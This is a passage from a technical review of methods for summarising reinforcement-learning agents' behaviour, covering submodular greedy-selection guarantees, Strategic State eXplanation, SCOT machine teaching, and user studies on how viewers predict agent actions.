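The method adds a clip whenever its marginal gain reaches a threshold, until the summary has $k$ clips. Suppose we knew the best possible score, OPT, and set the threshold at $\text{OPT}/(2k)$. If the summary fills up, each of its $k$ clips gained at least this much, so it scores at least half of OPT. If it doesn't fill up, the method rejected every missing clip of the best summary because its gain was below the threshold. Together, those clips could add less than $k\times\text{OPT}/(2k) = \text{OPT}/2$, so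 the summary again scores at least half of OPT.

Nobody knows OPT in advance, but it lies between the score of the best single clip and $k$ times that score. The program therefore builds several summaries in parallel, each with a different threshold, and returns the best. The spacing between thresholds reduces the guarantee by a small fraction, $\epsilon$. With a budget of five clips and thresholds 10% apart, about 25 summaries are enough. *Submodular Streaming in All Its Glory* (Kazemi, Mitrovic and colleagues, 2019) reduced the memory further by dropping thresholds that are too low given the score of the best summary so far.

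Like HIGHLIGHTS, Sieve-Streaming chooses clips as the agent plays, but HIGHLIGHTS has no comparable guarantee for coverage. Sieve-Streaming's guarantee holds for any order of clips, so it would also avoid the worst effects of order in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The method requires calculating each clip's gain as it arrives, which is possible for a fixed list of situations. Facility location is harder because its score depends on every state in the trace, including those the agent hasn't reached yet.

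Processing the recording in a single pass weakens the guarantee. Feldman, Norouzi-Fard and colleagues (2020) proved in *The One-way Communication Complexity of Submodular Maximization* that no one-pass algorithm can guarantee more than half of the best score by any fixed margin, unless its memory grows in proportion to the length of the stream. *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Submodular Maximization under Random Arrival Order* (2026) still lists this as the limit. A guarantee close to 63% is possible if the items arrive in random order, but the moments of a game do not. Shuffling the clips would mean storing the recording first, in which case lazy evaluation is the better choice.

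### When adding a clip can lower the score

Greedy selection can do very badly when a penalty for similar clips makes the objective non-monotone. Suppose a "hub" clip, perhaps a chaotic chase that partly resembles five different escapes, is worth 10 points, and clips of those five escapes are worth 9 each. The penalty subtracts 9 points for each escape included alongside the hub, but the escapes don't overlap with each other.

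With a budget of five, greedy selection takes the hub first because 10 is more than 9. Every other clip then has a gain of $9-9=0$, so the score stays at 10 even if the program adds more. The other five clips would have scored 45. With 100 such clips and a budget of 100, the result would be 10 out of 900, so greedy selection does not always reach any fixed percentage of the best possible score.

The proof fails at its first step because adding the hub to the best summary lowers the score from 45 to 10. There is then no guarantee that any of the remaining clips has a large gain.

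The rule "skip anything too similar", which Huber and colleagues used in their version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, fails in the same way. Suppose the hub is at the centre of a circle with a radius of 2.9, the other five states are evenly spaced around the edge, and states less than three units apart count as too similar. Neighbours on the circle are about 3.4 units apart, so all five could appear together. But the program takes the hub first, skips all five, and fills the other four places with less important states from elsewhere, if there are any. On a flat surface, only five states can surround a hub like this, but many more can when states are described by thousands of pixels.

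If each overlap with the hub subtracts 2 points instead of 9, adding a clip never lowers the score, so the usual guarantee applies. Greedy selection then takes the hub and four others for a score of $10+4\times7=38$, or 84% of the best score. More generally, the proof only uses sets of at most $2k-1$ clips, so for a budget of five, the guarantee holds if no clip's penalties against any eight others add up to more than its relevance.

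The guarantee weakens gradually as the objective becomes less monotone. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) calls an objective $m$-monotone if adding clips always preserves at least a fraction $m$ of the score, and proves that greedy selection then reaches at least $m(1-1/e)$ of the best score. In the hub example, $m$ is $10/45$, so greedy selection is guaranteed 14% of the best score, and it gets 22%.

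When the penalty has to stay large, choosing clips partly at random still gives a guarantee. At each step, the *random greedy* algorithm, which Buchbinder and colleagues published in 2014, finds the $k$ clips with the largest gains and adds one of them at random. If fewer than $k$ clips remain, it sometimes adds nothing. Its expected score is at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of the best possible score for any submodular objective that is never negative.

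In the hub example, the program has a one-in-five chance of choosing the hub at each step. It avoids the hub in 33% of runs, and its expected score is about 17.7, compared with 10 for ordinary greedy selection. If the program also skips any clip that would lower the score, it avoids the hub in 64% of runs and its expected score rises to 23.6. The 37% guarantee holds only on average, so it makes sense to run the program several times and keep the best summary. The chance that five runs of the improved version all include the hub is about 0.6%.

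The 37% guarantee requires that the score is never negative. In the six-situation example with $\lambda=4$, all four clips together scored −10, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Luss and colleagues' objective for choosing an agent's intermediate goals also subtracts a pairwise penalty, so it too needs to be checked for negative scores.

Theorists have improved on the 37% guarantee since 2014. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace the progress from 0.372 through 0.385 to 0.401 in *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints*. Their algorithm reaches 0.401 without random choices, which would suit an inspector who needs the same recording to always produce the same summary. Aggarwal and Du (2026) then raised the guarantee to 0.464 in *A (2√3−3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*, close to the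 limit of about 0.470 for any efficient algorithm. These algorithms are much more complicated than random greedy, though, and Dutta and colleagues regard the methods with the best guarantees as mainly of theoretical interest.

A designer may also want to keep a summary up to date while the agent is still playing, without replacing most of the clips each time. *Tight Bounds for Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization under a Cardinality Constraint* (Aggarwal, 2026) shows that an algorithm can stay close to a quarter of the best score so far while changing at most a fixed number of items each time a new item arrives. No algorithm with such a limit on changes can guarantee more than a quarter for every budget.

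### Clips that are worth more together

Objectives that reward complementary clips, such as an escape and a death in the same corner, aren't submodular. In 2011, Das and Kempe extended the greedy guarantee to monotone objectives of this kind. Their *submodularity ratio*, $\gamma$, measures how far an objective is from being submodular. For any summary and any group of clips outside it, we can divide the sum of the clips' separate gains by their gain as a group. $\gamma$ is the smallest such ratio, capped at 1, and it equals 1 if the objective is submodular.

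If the escape and the death are worth 1 each but 4 together, their ratio is $2/4=0.5$. The clips in the best summary can now add up to $1/\gamma$ times the sum of their separate gains, so each greedy step closes at least $\gamma/k$ of the gap instead of $1/k$. The guarantee becomes

$$1-\big(1-\tfrac{\gamma}{k}\big)^k\;\ge\;1-e^{-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ and a budget of five, the guarantee is 41%, and for larger budgets it never falls below 39%. If neither of the two clips adds value until the other is in the summary, $\gamma$ and the guarantee are both zero, and greedy selection may never find the pair.

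$\gamma$ is hard to calculate for a real recording because its definition covers every possible summary and every group of clips. If no other clips complement each other, the designer can avoid using $\gamma$ by treating the pair as a single candidate of double length, but then needs one of the methods for clips of different lengths.

### What the percentage measures

All these guarantees concern the value of the designer's objective. A summary with 67% of the best coverage score doesn't give the viewer 67% of the understanding that the best summary would. The percentage also depends on the scale of the objective. In the six-situation example, the greedy summary shows five of the six situations, or 83% of the maximum. If the score were the square root of the number of situations shown, the objective would still be monotone and submodular and would rank every summary in the same order, but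 the greedy summary would have 91% of the best score with exactly the same clips.

A high percentage also does not make up for a poor list of situations. Researchers have to test the summaries on viewers to find out whether a higher score helps people predict the agent's actions or notice its weaknesses.

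## Strategic states as an agent's intermediate goals

Importance scores find states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward, but they don't show where the agent is heading. Luss and colleagues developed Strategic State eXplanation (SSX) to find states that serve as the policy's intermediate goals. They prove that its objective is submodular, "leading to efficient high quality greedy selection". However, the objective subtracts a penalty for similar states, so the standard guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the optimal value may not apply.

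The simplest test is Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid split into four rooms connected by doors. The agent has to reach the top right corner. A state is just the agent's position, so the results fit on one map.

### Likely paths and groups of states

SSX starts with $f(s,s')$, the probability that the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step under its policy. The likelihood of a path is the product of its steps' probabilities. SSX gives each step a length of $-\log f(s,s')$ and finds the shortest path between every pair of states. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the shortest path is also the most likely one. For example, two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have a likelihood of 0.72 and a total length of 0.33. A direct step with a probability of 0.6 has a length of 0.51, so SSX selects the two-step path.

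SSX then divides the states into groups called *meta-states* using a form of *spectral clustering*, which treats the states as a network in which likely paths are strong links. It computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the network (the Laplacian), which give each state a short list of coordinates. Strongly linked states get similar coordinates, and a procedure much like k-means groups the states by those coordinates. In Four Rooms, cells in the same room have many likely paths between them, while different rooms connect only through the doors. With four groups, the meta-states matched the rooms almost exactly.

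This is an easy test, because walls shape the movements of almost any agent. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) applied spectral clustering to a table of how often an agent will visit each state later, given its current state. It used the clusters for planning rather than explanation, but in three mazes the boundaries between them also fell at the narrow corridors between rooms. In Four Rooms, which doors SSX picks, and in what order, is more informative than the fact that it picks doors.

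### Counting the paths out of a group

SSX looks for states that the agent passes through on many routes out of a group. For a state $s$ in group $\Phi$, it counts

$$C(s,\Phi)=\sum_{\substack{s'\in\Phi\\ s'\ne s}}\ \sum_{s''\notin\Phi}\mathbf 1[s\in T(s',s'')],$$

where $T(s',s'')$ is the set of states on the most likely path from $s'$ to $s''$. The term in the second sum is 1 if $s$ is on that path and 0 otherwise.

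Suppose a room has 25 cells, two of which are doors, and there are 75 cells outside it. From any cell in the room, the most likely path to 50 of the outside cells leaves through door A, and the most likely path to the other 25 leaves through door B. Door A therefore lies on $24\times50=1{,}200$ paths from the room's other 24 cells, and door B lies on $24\times25=600$.

All of these paths count equally, even those the agent would almost never follow. For example, paths to the bottom left count in full even if the agent always heads for the top right corner. Luss and colleagues mention that likelihoods could replace the 1s in the sum, which would reduce this problem.

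The counts also influence the grouping. SSX looks for groups that minimise

$$\sum_{\Phi}\sum_{s\in\Phi}\Big[\lVert x_s-c_\Phi\rVert^2-\eta\,C(s,\Phi)\Big],$$

where $x_s$ is the list of coordinates for state $s$, $c_\Phi$ is the centre of the group and $\eta$ sets the weight of the counts. A state can therefore join a group to which it has only weak links if many paths from that group pass through it. SSX starts with random groups, then repeatedly reassigns the states and recalculates the centres. Luss and colleagues argue that this process must settle because each round lowers the total. That is true of ordinary k-means, but here moving one state changes the counts of others, so a round could raise the total. Their short proof doesn't rule this out.

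Once the groups are fixed, SSX chooses a set $G$ of strategic states in each group by greedy selection, using the objective

$$F(G)=\sum_{g\in G}C(g,\Phi)-\lambda\sum_{\{g,h\}\subseteq G}\max\big(\gamma(g,h),\gamma(h,g)\big).$$

Here $\gamma(g,h)$ is the "value" of the most likely path from $g$ to $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent's final goal is the only strategic state in its group.

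In Four Rooms, SSX picked out the doors. In the two rooms next to the goal's room, its first choice was the door that leads directly into it. A viewer can see that the agent heads for a door and which one it prefers.

### What the submodularity proof leaves open

The proof is short because the objective is a form of relevance minus similarity, with path counts as the measure of relevance. The similarity penalties are never negative, so enlarging the set can't reduce a state's total penalty or increase the gain from adding that state.

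This argument does not rule out a negative gain, so the objective is not monotone in general, and the 63% bound does not follow from the proof. With large penalties, greedy selection can do as badly as it did with the hub clip. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* notes that adding a diversity term to a monotone objective often makes it non-monotone, and that measuring how far a function is from monotone seems difficult.

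The effect of the penalty also depends on whether $\gamma$ is a path's likelihood or its length. Luss and colleagues intend the penalty to favour states that are far apart, which it does if $\gamma$ is a likelihood. The penalty is then $0.9\lambda$ for two states joined by a path of likelihood 0.9, but only $0.01\lambda$ for two joined by a path of likelihood 0.01. If $\gamma$ is a length, the penalties for the same pairs are about $0.1\lambda$ and $4.6\lambda$, which favours states that are close together. The submodularity proof holds in both cases because neither quantity is negative.

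The paper doesn't make clear whether $\gamma$ is a path's length or its likelihood. It obtains $\gamma$ from a shortest-path algorithm, which suggests a length, but also suggests using $\gamma$ to weight paths by likelihood. Likelihood makes more sense. In Pac-Man, for example, eaten pellets don't come back, so the agent often can't return to an earlier state. If $\gamma$ were a length, it would be infinite for the path back, and most pairs of states would get an infinite penalty.

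A designer who prefers path lengths could add them to the score instead of subtracting them. The objective would no longer be submodular, because a new state's total distance to the others grows with the set. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) shows that a slightly different greedy algorithm still reaches at least half of the best score if the distances obey the triangle inequality. The larger of the two path lengths between a pair of states obeys it, so the guarantee would apply wherever the agent can travel in both directions.

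If $\gamma$ is a likelihood, the settings that Luss and colleagues published support the guarantee better than their proof does. They used $\lambda=0.1$ and five strategic states for their small Pac-Man game and Pong. A state's penalties against any eight others then total at most 0.8, which is less than the value of a single path. As long as every candidate lies on at least one path out of the group, the guarantee for five items holds, and greedy selection reaches at least 67% of the best score.

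Such a small penalty hardly encourages diversity. Five states form ten pairs, so the penalties can lower the score by at most one point in total. Counts are whole numbers, so if they enter the formula without rescaling, greedy selection would take the five states with the highest counts and use the penalty only to break ties. Larger penalties would do more to separate the states but could break the guarantee.

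Some similar objectives are monotone whenever $\lambda$ is below a fixed limit. *Submodlib* (2022), which describes a software library for submodular optimisation, gives the example of *graph cut*, whose limit is 0.5. Graph cut rewards an item's similarity to the whole collection and penalises its similarity to other chosen items. SSX has no such fixed limit, because its rewards are path counts and its penalties are likelihoods.

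### Counting each path once

The sum of path counts has another weakness. If two chosen states lie on the same path, SSX counts that path twice.

In the example, consider the cell just inside door A, and suppose that only paths to or from the door pass through it. It lies on $23\times50=1{,}150$ paths from other cells to door A, plus 25 from door A to the places beyond door B, for a total of 1,175. Without a penalty, the sum favours door A and this cell over the two doors:

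| Chosen states | Sum of path counts | Different paths covered |
|---|---|---|
| Door A and the cell inside it | 2,375 | 1,225 |
| Door A and door B | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Even with $\lambda=50$, the value that Luss and colleagues used in Four Rooms, the penalty would lower the first pair's score by at most 50, so that pair would still score higher. SSX may have found the doors anyway because of a narrower definition in the paper's appendix, which excludes the cell inside the door by counting a state as strategic only if it is the last one on a path before the path leaves the group.

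A simpler solution is to count the paths that pass through at least one chosen state. This is weighted set coverage with paths in place of situations, so it is monotone as well as submodular, and the standard greedy guarantee applies. It also needs no $\lambda$. After choosing door A, greedy selection would gain 600 paths from door B and only 25 from the cell inside door A. The two doors cover 96% of all paths out of the room, so a third state would add little.

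Researchers already use almost the same objective to monitor computer networks. *Incremental Deployment of Network Monitors Based on Group Betweenness Centrality* (Dolev, Elovici and colleagues, 2009) chooses locations that intercept as many shortest paths as possible and proves the 63% bound for greedy selection. *Maximum Betweenness Centrality* (Fink and Spoerhase, 2010) gives a shorter proof by treating each location as the set of paths that pass through it. It also constructs networks where greedy selection gets arbitrarily close to the 63% bound, so knowing that the sets come from shortest paths does not improve the guarantee.

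Dolev and colleagues' version can also keep monitors that are already in place. In simulated networks that grew from 100 to 2,000 nodes, keeping every old monitor in place required only about 2% more monitors on average. An explanation could similarly add strategic states to those a viewer already knows, although agents' paths may overlap differently from paths in computer networks.

### Looking only a few moves ahead

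SSX needs the most likely path between every pair of states, which is impossible to compute for a game with trillions of states. In larger games, it is limited to the states that the agent could reach within six to eight moves of a starting state. A game with five actions could have up to $5^8=390{,}625$ of these states after eight moves. In the small Pac-Man game, many moves lead to the same states, so the number grew as if there were only two or three actions, which would give between 256 and 6,561 states.

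Within these limits, SSX found some sensible goals. In Door-Key, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. At successive points in a run, the strategic states showed the agent facing the key, picking it up and opening the door. For an agent trained with an unlocked door, the strategic states showed it facing the door, going through and reaching the goal.

However, SSX can't show a goal beyond its horizon. If the key is too far away, a strategic state may only show the agent turning towards it and moving closer. Each explanation also depends on its starting state, so a viewer who wants to understand the whole policy needs explanations from several starting states. SSX has no method for choosing them, so the original problem of selecting a few states from millions remains.

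Luss and colleagues tested how much the horizon matters by varying it from three to six moves in the small Pac-Man game. Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state shifted by 0.7 to 1.3 squares on average, and the ghost's by 0.9 to 2.6. Removing three pieces of food from the starting board instead shifted Pac-Man's position by 0.63 squares. These shifts may be small partly because Pac-Man can't get far in three to six moves, so even states chosen at random would often be close together. A shift of one square can also be the difference between standing in front of a door and having gone through it.

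The path counts can also be approximate. Luss and colleagues halved the time needed to compute them by sampling the destinations, which shifted Pac-Man's position by less than one square on average.

### Intermediate goals and high-stakes states

Luss and colleagues compared strategic states with the states that score highest on best-minus-worst importance, the measure used by HIGHLIGHTS. They trained two policies on the small Pac-Man game, which has one ghost and one power pill. The "eat" policy earned rewards for eating food, and the "hunt" policy for eating the ghost.

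The "eat" policy lost points for eating the pill, so its most important states showed Pac-Man right next to the pill. The choice there matters a lot, but the agent isn't trying to get to that position. For the "hunt" policy, the most important states showed Pac-Man close to the ghost, where one wrong move could get him eaten. The "hunt" policy's strategic states showed him moving towards the ghost after eating the pill, or keeping away from the pill while the ghost was near it.

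These examples support the claim that high-stakes states are often poor guides to an agent's goals, but they don't show that SSX gives a better summary overall. Luss and colleagues looked at single important states, whereas HIGHLIGHTS shows clips that continue after the important moment, so a viewer might see Pac-Man avoid the pill and go for the food.

Choosing states by importance and choosing strategic states can each leave out useful states. A wrong step at a door in Four Rooms delays the agent by only a couple of moves, so the door may have low importance even though most routes pass through it. In Pac-Man, a corner where ghosts often trap the agent may lie on few routes, so SSX could leave it out. Someone who wants to know the agent's plan should see the door, while someone deciding when to take over the controls needs to see the corner.

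In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas without citing SSX. They multiply best-minus-worst importance by a measure of closeness to the goal, $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$, and average the result over a run. They tested this on runs recorded during training, when the agent was sometimes good and sometimes poor. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land safely, the five top-ranked runs had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. The top five by importance alone had an average reward of 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit.

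Clifford and colleagues also replaced individual actions in the top-ranked run and let the agent continue from there. Every change made the result worse, while some changes to the run chosen by importance alone improved its result. This shows the combined score is better at finding successful runs, but sorting the runs by reward would have found them directly. The experiment doesn't test whether closeness to the goal helps people recognise what an agent is trying to do. They acknowledge that their method offers less insight into a fully trained agent, because most of its runs are about equally good.

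No later work appears to extend SSX directly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with intermediate goals, still lists interpretable goal selection as a research opportunity.

### A user study with two Pac-Man policies

Luss and colleagues tested whether SSX explanations help people recognise a policy's aim. Participants saw explanations of the "eat" and "hunt" policies and said which policy each one described or answered "unclear". Each person answered 20 questions, ten with SSX and ten with a display based on VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a policy.

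The SSX explanations showed rows of game boards, with the strategic state highlighted on a pink background at the end of each row. The other display, Viper-D, showed five rules from the decision tree. For each rule, three boards highlighted where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill could be. Participants had technical backgrounds but were not necessarily AI experts. Before they began, they saw one worked example of each display.

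The study received 37 responses. Luss and colleagues removed five as probable duplicates because identical answers had arrived within 30 seconds of each other. The remaining participants identified the policy more accurately with SSX ($p=0.01$). They marked fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% for Viper-D. They also rated SSX higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

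The two displays differ in more than the choice of states. SSX shows complete boards that look like the game, while Viper-D viewers have to combine a rule with three maps of possible positions. Some of SSX's advantage may come from showing real situations, which randomly chosen boards would also do. The task also suits SSX, since intermediate goals are clues to whether an agent is pursuing food or ghosts, and it doesn't test whether viewers can predict the agent's next move near a ghost.

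The study did not include HIGHLIGHTS as a condition, so it can't show whether strategic states work better than high-stakes ones. Luss and colleagues left out methods of this kind partly because such methods require estimates of action values, although the researchers had estimated those values for their own comparison of important and strategic states.

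## Choosing states for viewers who must predict or compare agents

Importance scores and path counts describe the agent but don't account for the viewer. Someone who works beside a robot has to predict what it will do in situations the summary didn't show, while someone choosing between two robots needs to know where they differ. A designer can build a summary for either task by choosing the clips that would lead a viewer to the largest number of correct answers.

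### The summary as a lesson

*Machine teaching* is the problem of choosing training examples so that a learner ends up with a particular model. Lage and colleagues treat a summary this way, with the agent's policy as the lesson and the viewer as the learner. They look for

$$\max_T\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\,\pi\big)\quad\text{subject to } |T|=k,$$

where $T$ is a set of state-action pairs, $M$ is a model of how the viewer generalises from examples, and $\hat\pi(T,M)$ is the policy that such a viewer would infer from $T$. The function $\rho$ measures how closely the inferred policy matches the real one. It could be the share of unseen states in which the viewer predicts the right action.

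This objective doesn't include a state's importance. The summary can include an empty corridor if seeing it helps the viewer predict what the agent does in many other states, and it can leave out a narrow escape that the viewer would have predicted anyway. The choice of states depends heavily on the model $M$, and researchers have mostly used two kinds.

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the viewer infers the agent's rewards from its behaviour and uses them to predict what it will do. In *imitation learning*, the viewer expects the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar state. Suppose a passenger sees a self-driving car brake and merge behind a lorry. If she infers rewards, she may decide that they favour safety over speed and expect the car to give cyclists plenty of room. If she uses imitation learning, she will expect the car to brake behind the next lorry but will have little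 idea what it does near a cyclist.

### Viewers who infer the agent's reward

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, chose clips of a simulated car to help viewers infer its reward. The reward was a weighted sum of five features, including how sharply the car accelerated and its distance from another car. They modelled a viewer who knows the features but not their weights. This viewer starts with many equally likely sets of weights, and each clip rules out those that would have made the car drive differently.

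Choosing clips to eliminate wrong candidates is a set coverage problem in which the clips cover wrong candidates instead of situations. Greedy selection therefore eliminates at least 63% as many wrong candidates as the best set of clips of the same size.

Huang and colleagues extend this guarantee to the viewer's confidence in the true reward, but confidence isn't submodular. Suppose there are ten candidates, nine of them wrong, and clip A eliminates five of the wrong ones while clip B eliminates the other four. The viewer's confidence rises from 10% to 20% after A alone, to 17% after B alone, and to 100% after both, so B adds 7 percentage points by itself but 80 after A. Greedy selection picks the same clips for either objective, because the clip that eliminates the most candidates also raises confidence the most, but the 63% guarantee applies only to the number of candidates eliminated.

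A viewer with perfect inference needed only one clip, because every wrong candidate would have produced a slightly different path in that situation. Real viewers can't make such fine distinctions, so Huang and colleagues tried five models of less exact viewers. In the most successful one, a clip eliminates a candidate only if the candidate's path would differ from the path in the clip by more than a set distance on average.

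They tested the models on 161 people, who watched the clips and then chose which of four paths matched the car's driving style in each of six new traffic situations. Participants also rated their confidence, and confidence in a wrong answer lowered their score. Clips chosen using the best of the five models led to higher scores than the single clip chosen for perfect viewers ($p=0.025$), but Huang and colleagues picked this model after seeing the scores, so the comparison is biased in its favour. Scores were also not significantly higher with its clips than with clips from eight randomly chosen situations ($p=0.23$).

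The reason seems to be that some participants saw only one of two opposite strategies. Most of the informative situations allow both, such as speeding up to merge ahead of another car or slowing down to merge behind it. Participants who had seen only one strategy did worse on the other than participants who had seen neither, apparently because they concluded that the car always did what they had seen.

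Huang and colleagues then added clips until the summary showed every strategy. Participants who saw this version did better than those who saw random situations ($p=0.049$, which would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons). Participants who saw randomly chosen clips that also showed every strategy did not do significantly better than the random baseline ($p=0.159$), so the viewer model may have helped in some way beyond covering every strategy.

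### Covering the constraints on a reward

A list of candidate rewards has to be long to include the right one. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the list with a method called Set Cover Optimal Teaching, or SCOT. They assume that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of its features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the total amount of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following its policy from then on, with later amounts discounted. The action value is then $w\cdot\mu(s,a)$. A viewer who sees the agent choose $a$ over $b$, and who assumes that the agent acts optimally, can conclude that

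$$w\cdot\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu(s,b)\big)\ge 0.$$

Each choice therefore constrains the weights. The constraints from the whole policy leave exactly the rewards for which the policy is optimal.

Brown and Niekum give an example with six cells in two rows of three. The goal is in the top left corner, the cell next to it is grey, and the rest are white. From the top right corner, the agent takes the long way round through the bottom row to avoid the grey cell. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the whole policy comes down to two constraints:

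$$w_{\text{white}}\le 0,\qquad w_{\text{grey}}\le 2.539\,w_{\text{white}}.$$

White cells can't give a positive reward, or the agent would wander collecting reward instead of finishing. The penalty for a grey cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one, or the detour wouldn't be worth taking.

A run from the top right corner reveals both constraints. A run from the cell below the grey one reveals less, because the routes through and around the grey cell are equally long from there. The viewer learns that white cells aren't rewarding and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still have the same reward.

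SCOT chooses runs in three steps:

1. It calculates the constraints from the whole policy and removes any that the others already imply.
2. It runs the policy from each starting state and records which of the remaining constraints each run reveals.
3. It repeatedly adds the run that reveals the most new constraints, until the viewer has them all.

The last step is greedy set coverage, with constraints in place of situations. In the example, SCOT picks the run from the top right corner and stops, because that run covers both constraints. The run from below the grey cell covers only one. It also shows that grey is no better than white, which is true but too weak to count as the other constraint.

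An earlier method chose runs that shrank the volume of possible rewards, but it can stop too soon. If a run shows two equally good actions in the same state, the viewer learns that their values are equal. The possible rewards then form a flat slice with no volume, so the method stops even though the slice may still contain many different rewards. Brown and Niekum compared this method with SCOT on 20 random grids of 81 cells. SCOT used 17 state-action pairs on average, and a learning program that inferred the reward from them chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The earlier method, at its most precise setting, stopped after 8.5 pairs, and the program chose a wrong action in 18.6% of states. The earlier method also took nearly three hours, compared with about one second for SCOT.

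SCOT has to cover every constraint, so the number of runs it picks is only guaranteed to be within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible. Brown and Niekum state a factor of $1-1/e$, or about 63%, but that applies to the problem with a fixed budget. Lage and colleagues changed SCOT to stop at a fixed budget when they used it for summaries, so their version is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many constraints as the best summary of the same size. This doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because one missing constraint can leave the viewer with a reward that predicts the wrong action in many states.

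SCOT's biggest limitation for summaries is its assumption that the agent acts optimally. If a poorly trained Pac-Man agent walks into a ghost by mistake, a viewer who makes this assumption will conclude that the agent is rewarded for being eaten. Weak agents are often the ones people most need to understand, and there may be no sensible reward that explains everything they do.

Brown and Niekum also found that a learner can infer more if it knows that a teacher chose the examples. It can reason that if another feature had affected the agent's choices, the teacher would have picked a run that showed it. In simulations of a ball-sorting task, a program that used this reasoning learned faster than one that treated the examples as random. Brown and Niekum tested only programs, but the result is a reason to tell viewers how a summary was made.

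### Viewers who copy the nearest example

Choosing clips for viewers who infer rewards is a coverage problem, because each clip permanently rules out some possible rewards. Prediction accuracy doesn't always work this way, as a small example shows.

An agent can stand at any of ten points on a line. Its policy is to go left at points 1 to 5 and right at points 6 to 10. The viewer predicts that the agent will do what it did at the nearest point in the summary, and guesses if the summary is empty.

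| Points in the summary | Correct predictions out of ten |
|---|---|
| None | 5 on average |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 5 and 6 | 10 |

A viewer who sees only point 5 expects the agent to go left everywhere, and if she sees only point 6, she expects it to go right everywhere. Either way, she does no better than guessing. If she sees both points, she predicts every action correctly. Point 6 adds nothing to an empty summary but adds five correct predictions to a summary that contains point 5. Because its gain is greater for the larger summary, accuracy is not submodular. The weaker guarantee for clips that complement each other also drops to zero here.

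Accuracy isn't monotone either, since adding a truthful example can lower it. Points 1 and 10 give ten correct predictions, because the midpoint between them falls between 5 and 6. Adding point 8 reduces this to nine, because point 5 is now closer to 8 than to 1 and the viewer wrongly expects the agent to go right there.

Greedy selection still succeeds in this case because, whichever point it picks first, some second point gives ten correct predictions. Greedy selection can fail if the agent behaves unusually in a small region. Suppose the agent goes right at points 5 and 6 and left everywhere else. Showing point 4 gives eight correct predictions. Adding point 5 would reduce this to six, since the viewer would expect the agent to go right from point 5 onwards. Greedy selection therefore adds another "left" example. If that example is point 1, the third step has the same problem, and the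 summary never shows the agent going right. Points 4, 5 and 8 would have given ten correct predictions.

Lage and colleagues use a more flexible model of copying. It links states by how similar they are and spreads the actions in the summary along these links, so several nearby examples can influence one prediction. They then build the summary greedily. At each step, they add the pair that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in the states not yet shown:

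$$\langle s,a\rangle^*=\arg\min_{\langle s,a\rangle\in U}\ \sum_{\langle s',a'\rangle\in U\setminus\langle s,a\rangle}\mathbf 1\big[a'\ne\hat\pi^+(s')\big].$$

Here $U$ is the set of pairs not yet in the summary, and $\hat\pi^+$ is the viewer's prediction after seeing the new pair. The paper's formula has an equals sign inside the brackets, which would minimise the number of correct predictions, but the intention is clear from the text. This rule has no general guarantee, for the reasons above.

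### When the viewer doesn't fit the model

Lage and colleagues tested what happens when one kind of viewer sees a summary built for the other. They simulated both kinds of viewer in three tasks: a grid of coloured tiles worth different rewards, a small Pac-Man board with one pellet and one ghost, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which an agent reads six measurements from a patient and decides which of two drugs to give, if any.

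The simulated viewers generally predicted best from summaries built for their own way of reasoning, even in tasks where the other way worked better. Copying worked better for HIV treatment and Pac-Man, and reward inference in the grid. There were exceptions, such as in Pac-Man, where viewers who inferred rewards did about as well with summaries built for copying.

Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people for the HIV and grid tasks. Each participant saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares them with the simulated viewers on the same nine states:

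| Task | Summary built for | Simulated copying | Simulated reward inference | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Reward inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Reward inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

The simulated results are clear-cut partly because Lage and colleagues chose summaries and test states that would separate the two models. Random guessing would score 25% in the HIV task and 20% in the grid.

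In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the summary built for copying than with the one built for reward inference. This fits their own accounts, in which 78% described comparing the new patients with those in the summary and only one person described working out a goal. However, part of the advantage may have come from seeing more varied patients. The copying summary showed 12 separate states, while the other showed four runs of three consecutive states, and consecutive measurements from one patient are probably similar.

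In the grid, the choice of summary made no significant difference. Participants' methods were more mixed: 27% described reward inference, 15% described copying, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The 20 people in the analysis who described reward inference averaged 66%, against 27% for the 11 who described copying. Some participants used features that neither model contained. One thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to tile colours.

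A summary based on a viewer model can be nearly perfect for the modelled viewer and little better than guessing for a real one. A cautious designer might look for a summary that works tolerably for both kinds of viewer. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that some summaries came closer to this than others in Pac-Man and the HIV task. In the grid, every summary tested failed when the viewer used a model other than the one the summary was designed for.

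### Adapting to what a viewer already believes

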